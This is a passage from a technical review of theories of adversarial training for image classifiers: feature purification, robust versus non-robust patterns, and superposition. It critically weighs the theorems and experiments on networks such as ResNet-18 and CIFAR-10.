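Part (c) makes the result surprising because robust accuracy rises from almost zero to almost one while nearly all of each weight vector stays the same. In the example with 200 active patterns, the mixture has length 0.2 and the pure part has length 1, so deleting the mixture would change the squared norm by only about 4%. Li and Li prove a different kind of change for their data, where adversarial training strengthens the learning of robust features and suppresses the learning of non-robust ones.

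The full version of the theorem covers more values of k, but its two halves hold over different ranges. For data without noise, the proof that adversarial training succeeds requires k below about d^0.4, and the proof that clean training fails requires k above about d^0.33. Between these limits, adversarial training provably beats clean training. With a million patterns, and ignoring constants, this range is about 100 to 250 active patterns, so it excludes the main worked example, which has 400.

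### What the proof establishes about the mixture

In the appendix, Allen-Zhu and Li split each weight vector into gᵢ + vᵢ. Here gᵢ contains the few patterns the neuron won during clean training, and vᵢ contains everything else, including the mixture, so a network with only the weights gᵢ would be pure.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the loss is not a convex function of the weights, because neurons switch on and off. For each input, the proof therefore fixes which neurons are active on the clean version x and keeps that pattern for x + δ. The output is then linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in them. Within the allowed radius, the output with this fixed pattern is on average within about 1/log d of the real network's output.

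A small gradient step on a convex loss brings the weights closer to any point where the loss is clearly lower. The pure network's loss on perturbed inputs is almost as low as the clean-trained network's loss on clean inputs, so as long as the current network does clearly worse than that under attack, each step brings it closer to the pure network. The squared distance at the start is only about k²/d per neuron, which limits the number of such steps. Averaged over the whole adversarial phase, the loss under attack must therefore come within o(1) of the clean loss.

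This argument also proves part (c), because it shows that the weights stay within a small distance of the pure network throughout. It doesn't show that the distance falls to zero. Once the loss under attack is low, the proof no longer guarantees that the weights move closer, so some of the mixture could remain.

### Why a single gradient step is a good enough attack

FGM picks the worst perturbation for a linear function. In this model, the network with its switches frozen is exactly linear in δ, and the real network stays close to it for most inputs, so FGM's perturbation is nearly the worst for the real network as well. In other models, the error in FGM's linear approximation could be larger, and a stronger attack could exploit it.

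The proof of part (b) uses this to give a guarantee. When the average loss under FGM is low enough, almost every input has a margin of at least 10 under FGM. Switching the analysis from the real network to the linear one and back lowers the margin by at most 2. For these inputs, every other perturbation of the same length therefore leaves a margin of at least 8, so the predicted label does not change.

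The guarantee depends on the thresholds and the small radius, which together keep most neurons from switching on or off. A deep network can be much more nonlinear within that radius, and the theorem gives no reason to trust a one-step attack on a deep network.

### What a poor attack leaves behind

Parts (a) and (c) hold for any permitted attack, even a useless one. If the attack always returned δ = 0, the adversarial phase would just be more clean training. Accuracy against the attack would equal clean accuracy, the weights would hardly move, and the mixture would stay. Allen-Zhu and Li describe part (a) as showing that purification happens whatever the attack, but they qualify this in a footnote. A network trained against a bad attack need not remove all its mixtures, so no theorem about arbitrary attacks can specify the final features.

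With FGM, they conclude from part (b) that the mixture must be gone "at least in terms of functionality". The qualification is needed because mixtures that point in opposite directions can cancel in the output while remaining in the individual neurons. The theorem therefore excludes mixtures that an attacker can use but does not prove that every weight vector is clean, although the simplest way for gradient descent to remove the usable mixtures is to remove the shared direction Mw* from each neuron.

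### Perturbations limited in each coordinate

Theorem 5.4 covers ℓ∞ attacks and needs an extra assumption about the dictionary. The absolute values of each pattern's entries must sum to less than any fixed power of d, so each pattern is concentrated on few coordinates. A related condition limits how many patterns can share a coordinate.

The radius at which clean training fails follows from the ℓ₂ case. An attack of length √d/k² along Mw* spreads over about d coordinates, so it changes each by about 1/k². The theorem gives these radii, up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponents:

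- After clean training, the network is not robust at a radius of about 1/k².
- After adversarial training, it is robust to every perturbation up to a radius of about 1/k^1.75.

For k = 200, these values are about 0.000025 and 0.00009, so the proved improvement is a factor of about four. The true improvement may be larger. If each pattern is a single coordinate, an attack on 200 active patterns lowers the output of a pure network by only about 200ε, and the predicted label should stay the same until ε is near 1/k, or 0.005. Allen-Zhu and Li state the theorem for k between a very small power of d and d^0.399, but their appendix proves that clean training fails only when k is above about d^0.33, as in the ℓ₂ case.

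### Starting from a clean-trained network

Adversarial training usually starts from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li give two reasons for starting from a clean-trained network instead. First, it does no harm. In their 2020 experiments with four attacks, the two starting points gave robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. Second, it makes the features comparable. Two networks trained separately from random weights can compute similar functions with their neurons in a different order, or with the work divided differently among them. Even two runs from the same random weights can soon diverge because of randomness in training. Continuing from one clean-trained network makes it possible to follow each neuron and see which part of it changes.

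For random starts, they infer that adversarial training should prevent the network from learning the mixtures, rather than remove them afterward. The gradient calculation supports this, since an attack along Mw* opposes the mixture whenever it begins to grow. But the proof does not carry over, because it measures progress by the distance to the pure network gᵢ, which is defined by the patterns each neuron has already won. A proof for random starts would also have to show that neurons still win their patterns while an attack distorts the inputs.

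Purification also needs to continue for as long as the hidden weights are learning. Allen-Zhu and Li note that even if every neuron started as a pure pattern, clean training would add the mixture. Retraining an adversarially trained network on clean data should therefore bring the mixture back, unless the hidden layer is frozen.

### Purification without class labels

Many networks first learn from a large general dataset, often without labels, and then adapt to a specific task. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* extends the theory to contrastive learning, a common method for the first stage. The network receives similar pairs of inputs, which contain the same patterns z with different noise, like two views of one object, and dissimilar pairs, whose patterns are independent. It turns each input into a vector and scores the pair by the inner product of the two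 vectors, which should be high for similar pairs and low for dissimilar ones.

The paper keeps the sparse coding model, but it compares the losses of possible networks regardless of how training might reach them, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li follow gradient descent. It considers only networks whose thresholds filter out noise and let active patterns through. Each neuron may respond to several patterns with similar strength, but to far fewer than d/k of them. The impure neurons here are therefore combinations of a limited number of patterns, unlike the faint mixtures of nearly all patterns in Theorem 5.2.

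The paper proves that, with ordinary labels, many networks in this class have almost the lowest possible clean loss, even some with bundled patterns. However, if a network's adversarial loss is close enough to the minimum, all but a vanishing share of its neurons each respond to a single pattern. This result gives more detail about individual neurons than Theorem 5.3 does, but it does not show that training finds such a network.

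For contrastive learning, the analysis constrains the output layer to reverse the hidden layer's weights. Bundled and pure networks then produce nearly the same vectors on clean inputs, so any difference in loss under attack comes from the bundling.

That difference appears almost entirely in dissimilar pairs. Suppose an attacker perturbs one input and activates a bundled neuron, falsely signaling a pattern that the input lacks. In a similar pair, the other input lacks the pattern too, so the inner product multiplies the false signal by zero. In a dissimilar pair, the other input may contain the pattern, in which case the score changes. In a simulation with 1,000 patterns, about 10 of them active, increasing the number of patterns per neuron from one to ten raised the loss on attacked dissimilar pairs from 0.83 to 0.99. The clean loss stayed at 0.74, and the loss on similar pairs did not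 change.

Adversarial training favours pure neurons even without class labels. The theorem behind this result assumes a particular relation between bundling and how much signal leaks from one pattern to another. The paper checks this relation by simulation but does not derive it.

### When a new task inherits the robustness

In the analysis, adapting the network to a new task means freezing the hidden layer and training a new output layer on clean data. The new task may have different labels and a different distribution of z, but its inputs must use the same dictionary M. If every hidden neuron responds to exactly one pattern, an attack of radius ε raises the new task's loss by only about ε√k, the same increase as from attacking the active patterns directly. Clean pre-training doesn't guarantee this, because the increase is much larger for some networks with the lowest clean loss.

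The condition is strict. The result for labelled data allows a vanishing share of impure neurons, but the guarantee for new tasks allows none.

The paper's 2024 experiments used a ResNet-18 that went through clean training and then adversarial training. A new output layer then learned to classify CIFAR-10 from clean images. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, are collections of small photographs.

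| Pre-training data | Clean pre-training | Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.1% | 13.1% | 15.0% |

Adversarial training directly on the CIFAR-10 task reached 49.5% robust accuracy, so the frozen network kept most of its robustness when the images came from the same collection. It kept far less with other photographs. Classifying the new images may require patterns that the network never learned, or its neurons may not have been pure enough. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. They do show that the hidden layers matter, because adversarially training just the output layer of a clean-trained network gave only 10.9% robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy to 47.7%.

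Robustness can be inherited without sparse patterns, so it is not evidence of purification on its own. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds a new task's adversarial loss by its clean loss plus a term that grows with the adversarial contrastive loss. The bound assumes only that the new output layer does not react too sharply to changes in its input. Under that assumption, an attack that barely changes the network's internal representation also barely changes its answer, whatever patterns the individual neurons have learned.

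Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves inheritance in a model with no thresholded neurons. The model learns each new task from clean examples in its input, without changing its weights. After adversarial pre-training on many tasks, a sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks of the same family as the number of examples grows, but after clean pre-training it does not, even with unlimited data. For classes with means ±μ and covariance Σ, the best clean classifier weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ, and the best robust one by (Σ + tI)⁻¹μ, where t grows with the radius of the attack. Adversarial pre-training teaches the model to compute the robust classifier from clean examples.

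## Do real image networks show purified features?

The proof splits a network's weights into a pure part and a dense mixture, but nobody can do this for a real image network because the true dictionary of a set of photographs is unknown. Researchers have to look for the consequences of purification instead. If adversarial training purifies features, robust accuracy should rise while each neuron keeps most of its weights, and the part that training removes should be dense and shared between neurons. Between 2020 and 2022, Allen-Zhu and Li tested for these effects on CIFAR-10 in networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-34.

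### Robust accuracy rises, but clean accuracy falls

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, adversarial training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 from almost zero to 49.5%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.5% to 81.0%.

The rise in robust accuracy fits the theory, but the loss of more than 14 points of clean accuracy does not follow from it. In the sparse coding model, the mixtures contribute very little to the output on clean images, so a network that loses only its mixtures should classify those images about as well as before. Something else must have changed in the ResNet-18, or the images must lack patterns strong enough to survive an attack of this size.

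With more resources, adversarial training can avoid a large loss of clean accuracy. In April 2026, the top entry for ℓ∞ attacks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Its training included 300 million additional synthetic images.

### How far each neuron turns

In a convolutional network, a neuron's weight vector is a filter, a small block of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the filters at different stages of training by the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

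similarity(w, w′) = |w·w′| / (‖w‖₂ ‖w′‖₂)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. For most neurons, it was at most about 0.2 between the random starting weights and the trained weights, but at least about 0.8 between the clean-trained weights and the weights after further adversarial training.

The low values show that clean training turned the filters almost completely away from their random start, so these networks did not train lazily. For a small filter, a similarity of 0.2 is about what chance would give. Two random vectors with n entries have a typical similarity of 1/√n, which is 0.19 for a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours.

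The high values suggest that adversarial training kept most of what clean training had learned. If it had discarded the old features and learned new ones, the similarity would have been near chance again. But 0.8 is a lenient limit. If adversarial training subtracts a vector from a filter and leaves a remainder perpendicular to that vector, a similarity of 0.8 means the subtracted vector held 36% of the filter's squared length. In the earlier example with 200 active patterns, removing the mixture takes away only about 4% and leaves a similarity of 0.98. A neuron could therefore lose about nine times as much of its squared length as the example predicts and still meet the limit.

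The similarity also does not show what adversarial training removed from a filter. A filter can turn by the same angle whether it loses a faint mixture of every pattern, loses one non-robust texture, or gains one robust edge. The same measurements are therefore compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which the network stops using non-robust patterns in the data.

The starting point may also explain some of the similarity. The adversarial phase starts from weights that already fit the images, and these may move less than random weights would under any new objective. A useful control would be to train the clean network further on a different task, for the same length of time, and measure how far its filters turn.

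### What pictures of the filters show

Pictures of network weights, such as AlexNet's filters, made the idea of purification persuasive. In 2024, *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* reported a similar result for a ResNet-18, whose adversarially trained filters tended to contain fewer colours. Several were also concentrated around a central point, with less clutter nearby.

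A filter can be simpler without being purer. The one pattern a pure neuron matches could be colourful or irregular, and a smooth filter could be a blend of several smooth patterns. Adversarial training might also remove fine detail from the filters because small perturbations can easily imitate it. In that case, the filters would lose a particular kind of pattern rather than a mixture of all of them.

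Deeper neurons are harder to judge by eye because their weights act on the outputs of other neurons. Researchers usually visualize such a neuron by following gradients through every layer below it to find an image that activates it strongly. If adversarial training cleans up the lower layers, this image can become sharper even when the neuron's own weights have not changed.

### Robust lower layers are not enough

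The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether fragility arises higher up in a deep network. They froze the lower layers of an adversarially trained network, reset the layers above to random weights, and trained those layers on clean images. Robust accuracy was still 0% after this clean stage, which was followed by another round of adversarial training.

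The frozen layers came from a robust network, so they were good enough to support one. The layers above must therefore have learned to use the frozen layers' outputs in a fragile way. This fits the claim that clean training adds mixtures at every level and adversarial training has to remove them from each. It also counts against the argument, at least for real images, that a network of any depth is robust once its first layer is pure. Either purity in the first layer does not protect the layers above, or adversarial training does not make a real first layer pure enough.

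By contrast, the ResNet-18 in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* kept most of its robustness when only the output layer was trained on clean images. Training that layer adversarially instead raised robust accuracy only from 42.9% to 48.4%. The two papers use different attacks and architectures, but their results suggest that clean training does most of its damage to robustness when it can change the hidden layers, and little when it trains only a linear output layer.

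The layer-by-layer experiment shows where the network is fragile, but not what form the fragility takes. Upper layers that learn to rely on non-robust combinations of the lower layers' outputs would also have a robust accuracy of 0%, whether or not their weights contain small, dense components. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing which patterns the frozen layers pass upwards and checking whether each neuron above has one large component and many tiny ones.

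### Rebuilding images and perturbations from filters

A more direct test concerns the density of the attack. According to the theory, an image combines a few dictionary patterns, but the perturbation that fools a clean-trained network combines nearly all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li used the first-layer filters of an adversarially trained network as a stand-in for the unknown dictionary and tried to rebuild images from them. Sparse reconstruction of this kind chooses coefficients cᵢ that minimise

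‖x − Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ‖₂² + λ Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every non-zero coefficient, so most coefficients become exactly zero if a few filters are enough. A small share of the filters was enough to reconstruct images. As the theory predicts, adversarial perturbations against a clean-trained network had no such sparse reconstruction.

The result for images supports the sparse coding model as a description of photographs, but it is weak evidence about how adversarial training changes features. Many sets of edge-like filters can represent photographs sparsely, including sets obtained without adversarial training. Using adversarially trained filters as the dictionary is also somewhat circular, because it assumes the filters are pure, which is the point in question.

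The result for perturbations is more relevant, because a perturbation made of a few non-robust patterns could have turned out sparse. But random noise is also dense in such a dictionary, so density alone does not confirm the theory's much more specific prediction that the perturbation points along Mw*. Adversarial training might also have removed the fragile patterns in real images from the filters, and therefore from the dictionary. A perturbation built from a few such patterns could then look dense.

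### Low-rank updates

The fourth version of Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, from June 2022, adds experiments showing that adversarial training works through low-rank updates to the weights. The connection with purification is easiest to see in the two-layer model. Write the neurons' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W. Every neuron's mixture is approximately a multiple of the same vector Mw*, so removing the mixtures changes the matrix by

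ΔW ≈ −c (Mw*)ᵀ,

where c is a column vector with one entry for each neuron. This is a matrix of rank one, because all its rows point along the same line. If adversarial training had to give each neuron its own new pattern, the rows of ΔW would point in many directions and the rank would be high.

A rank-r update to a matrix with m rows and n columns is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, so it has r(m + n) adjustable numbers instead of mn. The largest layers of a standard ResNet-34 have 512 filters with 4,608 weights each, about 2.4 million weights in total per layer. A rank-10 update to one of them has 51,200 adjustable numbers, about 2% as many.

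Such a low-rank change can make a network robust, which is good evidence that clean training has already learned much of what a robust network needs. Adversarial training therefore doesn't need to rebuild every neuron independently. The experiment adds to the similarity measurements because a change to the weights can be small but high-rank, or large but low-rank.

But an update can be low-rank without purifying features. Engineers routinely adapt large language models to new tasks with low-rank updates, and few people would say that all of those updates remove a dense mixture. A low-rank update could also suppress a few non-robust patterns across a whole layer. The theory would have more support if the main directions of the update matched the average image of each class, because the average of yx points along Mw* in the two-class model. With ten classes, the first layer's update should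 have roughly ten such directions.

### Purification by random masking

If impure features cause fragility, other methods that purify them should also improve robustness. Wen and Li argued in 2021 that random masking can purify features in contrastive learning. Masking hides random parts of the inputs so that two views of the same object share less incidental content. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* tested this augmentation and found that it did not effectively improve robustness unless combined with adversarial training.

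The paper offers an explanation consistent with the theory. Random masking sets the thresholds just high enough to separate the patterns, but resisting an attack requires higher thresholds, so that perturbations do not switch neurons on or off. On this view, pure weights are necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The masking may also have failed to purify the features of a real ResNet-18, but we cannot tell from the accuracy figures. Either way, a theory of robustness based on weight vectors alone would be incomplete.

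### Can a clean-trained network guide adversarial training?

In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) use dense mixtures to explain why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. They assume each class has two patterns, such as a car's wheels and windows. In each class, 60% of the images contain both patterns, 20% contain only the first and 20% contain only the second.

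Suppose the network has learned to recognise wheels. In clean training, learning to recognise windows as well is always worthwhile, because it helps with cars that show no wheels. In adversarial training, the new weights for windows initially contain a mixture that training has not yet removed, and an attacker can exploit it on the many images where wheels were already enough. Adversarial training may then not favour learning windows at all.

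Zhou and Pei give a numerical example. Each recognised pattern adds 1 to the score of the correct class. Under attack, the mixture attached to wheels adds 0.9 to the score of a wrong class, and the newer mixture attached to windows adds 2.4. Learning windows lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.52 to 0.21 for a car with wheels and windows, and raises it from zero to 0.20 for a car with windows only. Because cars with both patterns are three times as common, the average probability over the class falls by about 0.15.

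The conclusion depends on the value 2.4, which Zhou and Pei chose for the example and did not measure. If the new mixture added less than 1 to the wrong class, learning windows would help on both kinds of image from the start. Zhou and Pei also describe k in the coefficient k/d as the number of classes, but in the theorem it is the number of active patterns in an input. Their argument plausibly extends the theory, but the theorem does not give the mixture's size.

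Their proposed remedy is to let a clean-trained network guide the adversarial one. The adversarial network starts from the clean-trained weights, so it does not have to learn both patterns under attack. It then learns to match the clean network's predictions on unperturbed images, even though it receives perturbed ones. The predictions are softened, which spreads some probability over the less likely classes and makes them easier to imitate. A further term in the loss penalises differences between the network's answers to clean and perturbed versions of the same image. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

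| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training with PGD | 83.92% | 51.71% |
| Full guided method | 83.45% | 56.80% |
| Guided method without the clean-trained start | 82.50% | 55.72% |
| Guided method without the clean network's predictions | 82.20% | 55.34% |
| Guided method without the penalty on differing answers | 86.54% | 54.23% |

The full method gained about five points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Removing the clean-trained start reduced that gain by only 1.1 points, and removing the clean network's predictions reduced it by 1.5. The penalty on differing answers contributed more to robustness, although it lowered clean accuracy. Clean training evidently produces something that adversarial training can use, but removing either form of guidance alone left most of the gain.

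The results also depended on network size. Zhou and Pei tested five earlier methods with a clean-trained network as the teacher. All five gave lower accuracy under PGD than standard adversarial training for a ResNet-18 (45.8% to 50.8%, against 51.7%), but higher accuracy for the larger WideResNet-34-10 (58.2% to 60.7%, against 56.8%). Zhou and Pei attribute the reversal to the smaller network struggling to imitate a clean network's predictions while under attack. Softened predictions can also improve training for reasons unrelated to mixtures, for example by discouraging overconfidence. Since Zhou and Pei take the dense mixture from the theory and do not measure it in their networks, it is unclear from the accuracy gains whether guidance works by removing it.

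## Does adversarial training clean existing features or replace them?

According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training only cleans up the features a network already has. It will "neither learn new, robust features nor remove existing, non-robust features". In their experiments, most filters kept roughly the same direction after adversarial training. Two different neurons usually had a similarity of at most about 0.2, so this result isn't explained by all filters looking alike.

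In other accounts, the network changes which patterns it uses. Li and Li give the most detailed of these. Yuanzhi Li co-wrote both that paper and the one arguing that adversarial training cleans existing features, so the two accounts do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

### Strong patterns in few patches, weak ones in many

In Li and Li's model, each of k classes has two patterns, a robust one u and a non-robust one v. All 2k patterns are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each lies along a single coordinate axis. An input with label y is a list of patches, and each patch has one of two forms:

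- robust patch: α u_y + noise
- non-robust patch: β v_y + noise

The strength α is much larger than β, but there are far more non-robust patches. More exactly, the sum of β^τ over the non-robust patches is much larger than the sum of α^τ over the robust ones, for some fixed τ ≥ 3. A cat's ears, for example, fill only a few patches of a photograph, while the texture of its fur fills many and looks like noise to a person. The attack has an ℓ∞ radius ε of the same order as β, so it can erase a weak pattern but only slightly weaken a strong one.

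The network has one hidden layer, and each of its filters scans every patch. The score for class i is

Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ(wᵢᵣ·xₚ),

where r runs over the filters of class i and p over the patches. The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative inputs, grows as a cube for small positive ones and becomes linear for large ones.

Robust and fragile solutions can have equally low clean loss here, so the network's robustness depends on which solution gradient descent reaches. If each class has a single filter that is a large multiple of its weak pattern v, the clean loss is close to zero, but an attack fools the network on almost every input. Using u instead of v gives the same low clean loss and makes the network robust.

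Li and Li prove where it ends up when d, the number of coordinates in a patch, is large. Training starts from random weights and uses a small learning rate and a number of examples polynomial in d. With high probability:

- **Clean training (Theorem 4.3)** gives nearly perfect clean accuracy. The network still answers correctly when zeros replace all the strong patterns, so the weak ones are enough for it. An attack that removes v_y from the weak patches and inserts the weak pattern of another class fools it on nearly every input.
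- **Adversarial training (Theorem 4.4)** gives nearly perfect robust accuracy. The network answers correctly when zeros replace all the weak patterns.

The attack in Theorem 4.3 depends only on the data, so it works on every network that clean training produces in this model. The attack along Mw* in the sparse coding model also transfers between networks.

### Why the weak patterns win under clean training

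During training, each filter is approximately A u + B v for its own class, where A and B start at small random values. While they are small, the activation is cubic, and each step of clean training makes these additions:

- to A: c A² × (the sum of α³ over the robust patches)
- to B: c B² × (the sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

The factor c is the same in both lines and combines the learning rate with the network's remaining error on the class. A pattern's strength is multiplied in three times, twice through the slope of the cubic activation and once because the gradient is proportional to the patch.

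Li and Li simulated this race with two classes and 16 patches per input. One patch had a strong pattern of strength 2, and the other 15 had weak patterns of strength 1. A's growth therefore has a weight of 2³ = 8, and B's has a weight of 15 × 1³ = 15.

The gap widens quickly because each coefficient grows in proportion to its own square. If A and B start equal and c stays constant, A has only about doubled by the time B becomes large. To become large first, A would have to start almost twice as large as B. This is unlikely with 100 filters per class, because the largest of 100 random values of A is usually close to the largest of 100 random values of B. Once B is large, the network classifies its training data well, c falls towards zero, and A stops growing.

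The result depends on how far the weak patches outnumber the strong ones. With two strong patches and fourteen weak ones, the weights would be 16 and 14. Clean training would then tend to favour the robust pattern, and the network might not need adversarial training.

### How the attack reverses the race

Li and Li's training attack takes one gradient step that lowers the score of the correct class, then clips the result to the radius ε. This removes a share of each pattern present. For a strong pattern, the share is the smaller of ε/α and a quantity that grows with the cube of the network's A coefficients. For a weak pattern, β and B replace α and A. The pattern's growth is then multiplied by (1 − share)³.

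Early in training, the network barely responds to any pattern, so the attack's gradient step removes almost nothing. At this stage, adversarial training behaves like clean training, and the network learns the weak patterns fastest. Later, B becomes large enough for the attack on the weak patterns to reach full strength.

The simulation used an attack radius of 1.2. At full strength, this attack cancels every weak pattern, so the weight on B's growth falls from 15 to zero. The attack can only reduce the strong pattern's strength from 2 to 0.8, so the weight on A's growth never falls below 0.8³, or about 0.5. A grows slowly, but B has stopped growing, so A eventually overtakes it.

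In the simulation, the network's clean accuracy reached 100% before around epoch 150 of 1,000, while its robust accuracy stayed at zero. After that, the weak patterns grew more slowly, and the strong patterns and robust accuracy began to rise. Nothing in the growth equations makes B smaller, so the network keeps its weak patterns as the strong ones grow.

The simulated robust accuracy cannot cover every perturbation of size 1.2. Inputs from different classes differ by at most about 2 in any coordinate, so a point halfway between them is within 1.2 of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both classes. An attack that only lowers the correct class's score, like the one used in training, can miss such points.

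The theorem avoids this overlap by making α much larger than ε, but an attacker could instead add the strong pattern of a wrong class, with strength ε, to every patch. Under the model's density condition, there are so many patches that these small additions should outweigh the few genuine strong patterns. This is hard to reconcile with Theorem 4.4, which covers every perturbation within the radius, so it is safest to read the theorem as describing attacks that weaken the patterns already present.

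### Tests on digits and photographs

Real images do not come with labelled robust and non-robust patches, so Li and Li built substitutes. For each image, they searched for another image that produced nearly the same internal representation in a chosen network. They called the new image a non-robust version if that network was clean-trained and a robust version if it was adversarially trained. They then trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and tracked accuracy on both versions. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two.

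On all three datasets, clean training mainly improved accuracy on the non-robust versions, while adversarial training improved accuracy on the robust versions and limited it on the non-robust ones.

These results fit the patch model, but the purification account predicts them too. An image built to match a clean-trained network can carry its label in a faint component along Mw*. A purified network ignores that component, so its accuracy on such images would be low even if each neuron still matched its original pattern. The test measures which images a network can classify, and that can change without the patterns changing.

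### Networks that store more than they have room for

A third account starts from superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Researchers who study superposition call each of these directions a feature. Below, "stored feature" means one of these directions, as distinct from a neuron's weight vector.

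*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) connected the idea with adversarial examples, but its authors hesitated to say how much it explains in practice. The toy model compresses an input x of 100 numbers to 20 and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores input i. Most inputs are zero at any one time, so the stored features rarely interfere with each other, and the ReLU suppresses small amounts of interference. However, an attacker can activate many features at once.

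To estimate roughly how much this helps, suppose the 100 directions are random unit vectors in 20 dimensions. Two of them then have a typical inner product of 1/√20, or about 0.22. Before the ReLU, changing input i by δ shifts its own reconstruction by δ. Changing the other 99 inputs by a total L2 length of δ, with well-chosen signs, shifts it by about 0.22 × √99 × δ, or 2.2δ.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained such models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension than clean-trained ones. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap between stored features was about twice as high after clean training. But the pattern of overlaps looked very similar in both, so adversarial training had led the model to store fewer features without completely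 rearranging them.

In this model, as in the dense mixture, many small contributions add up under attack. But the dense mixture appears even when a network has room to store every pattern separately. Superposition could also explain the loss of clean accuracy, which purification does not explain. If robustness requires a network to store fewer features, the network has less information to classify with.

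Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. When the number of features used at a time was the same, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause. But activations that vary along only a few directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the layer uses superposition.

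Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training can also increase the number of stored features. They measured how evenly a layer's total activity spreads over the candidate features found by an autoencoder, and converted this into an effective number of features. In small networks on easy two-class tasks, adversarial training as much as doubled this number. On ten-class tasks, it lowered the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers rose up to fourfold. This rise disappeared when the network was only a quarter of its usual width.

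The counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they are more useful for comparisons than as absolute numbers. Still, a fourfold rise is hard to explain if adversarial training only removes features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks add defensive features when they have spare capacity and otherwise have to prune.

A network could also keep all its stored features and change only the angles between them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. In a synthetic task, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes,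 none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and leave open how adversarial training changes the angles.

### A toy model that drops 70 features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asks which stored features disappear. The experiment uses the same toy model, but Elimadi multiplies 30 of the 100 inputs by 6.0, calling them robust, and the other 70 by 0.2, calling them non-robust. A stored feature counts as dropped if its column in W is shorter than 0.01.

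The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels (0.78 to 0.90), while the clean-trained model dropped none at the two highest levels. This suggests that adversarial training discards non-robust features, although those features are also the small ones, and the attack is large compared with them.

The input sizes follow from how the data is generated. At a sparsity of 0.88, an input is non-zero 12% of the time, and its value before scaling is then between 0.88 and 1. An active robust input therefore has a size of about 5.6, and an active non-robust one about 0.19. The attack radius is 10% of the average input length, or about 1, which is five times the size of an active non-robust input. Typically about eight non-robust inputs are active, and the attacker could erase all of them together with roughly half of this radius.

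The model also gains little from keeping the non-robust features. It is trained to minimise squared error, so an active robust input matters 30² = 900 times as much as an active non-robust one. The clean-trained model still kept all 70 at the higher sparsities, so small size alone does not make a model drop a feature. But once an attack can freely create or erase these inputs, storing them reduces the error by almost nothing. Random noise of a suitable size might have the same effect.

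The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that adversarial training can completely remove a feature when the attack is much larger than the feature. Li and Li's growth equations do not predict this. The experiment does not show that non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues disappear, because their definition requires a feature to predict a label, and this model has no labels. Elimadi describes the grouping as an approximation for this reason.

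Telling whether the model drops inputs because they are fragile or because they are small would require a different attack, such as one that can alter only 35 of the 70 small inputs. If the model then dropped only those 35, their exposure to the attack would be the cause, since all 70 are the same size.

The experiment also cannot fully explain why superposition falls. In the original toy model, all 100 inputs have the same distribution, so none is more fragile than another before training. Elimadi repeated that version too, and adversarial training again dropped more features than clean training. Evidently, a network can reduce overlap by dropping some features even when none start out weaker than the others.

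Elimadi adds that the dropped features overlapped more harmfully with the rest. This is difficult to interpret because the paper defines overlap using the matrix WWᵀ, which has one row for each of the 20 dimensions, rather than WᵀW, which has one row for each of the 100 features. Even with WᵀW, the dropped features' columns in W have almost no length, so their directions mean little.

### Changes during adversarial training itself

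So far, we have compared a clean-trained network with an adversarially trained one. The patterns a network uses can also change during a single adversarial training run.

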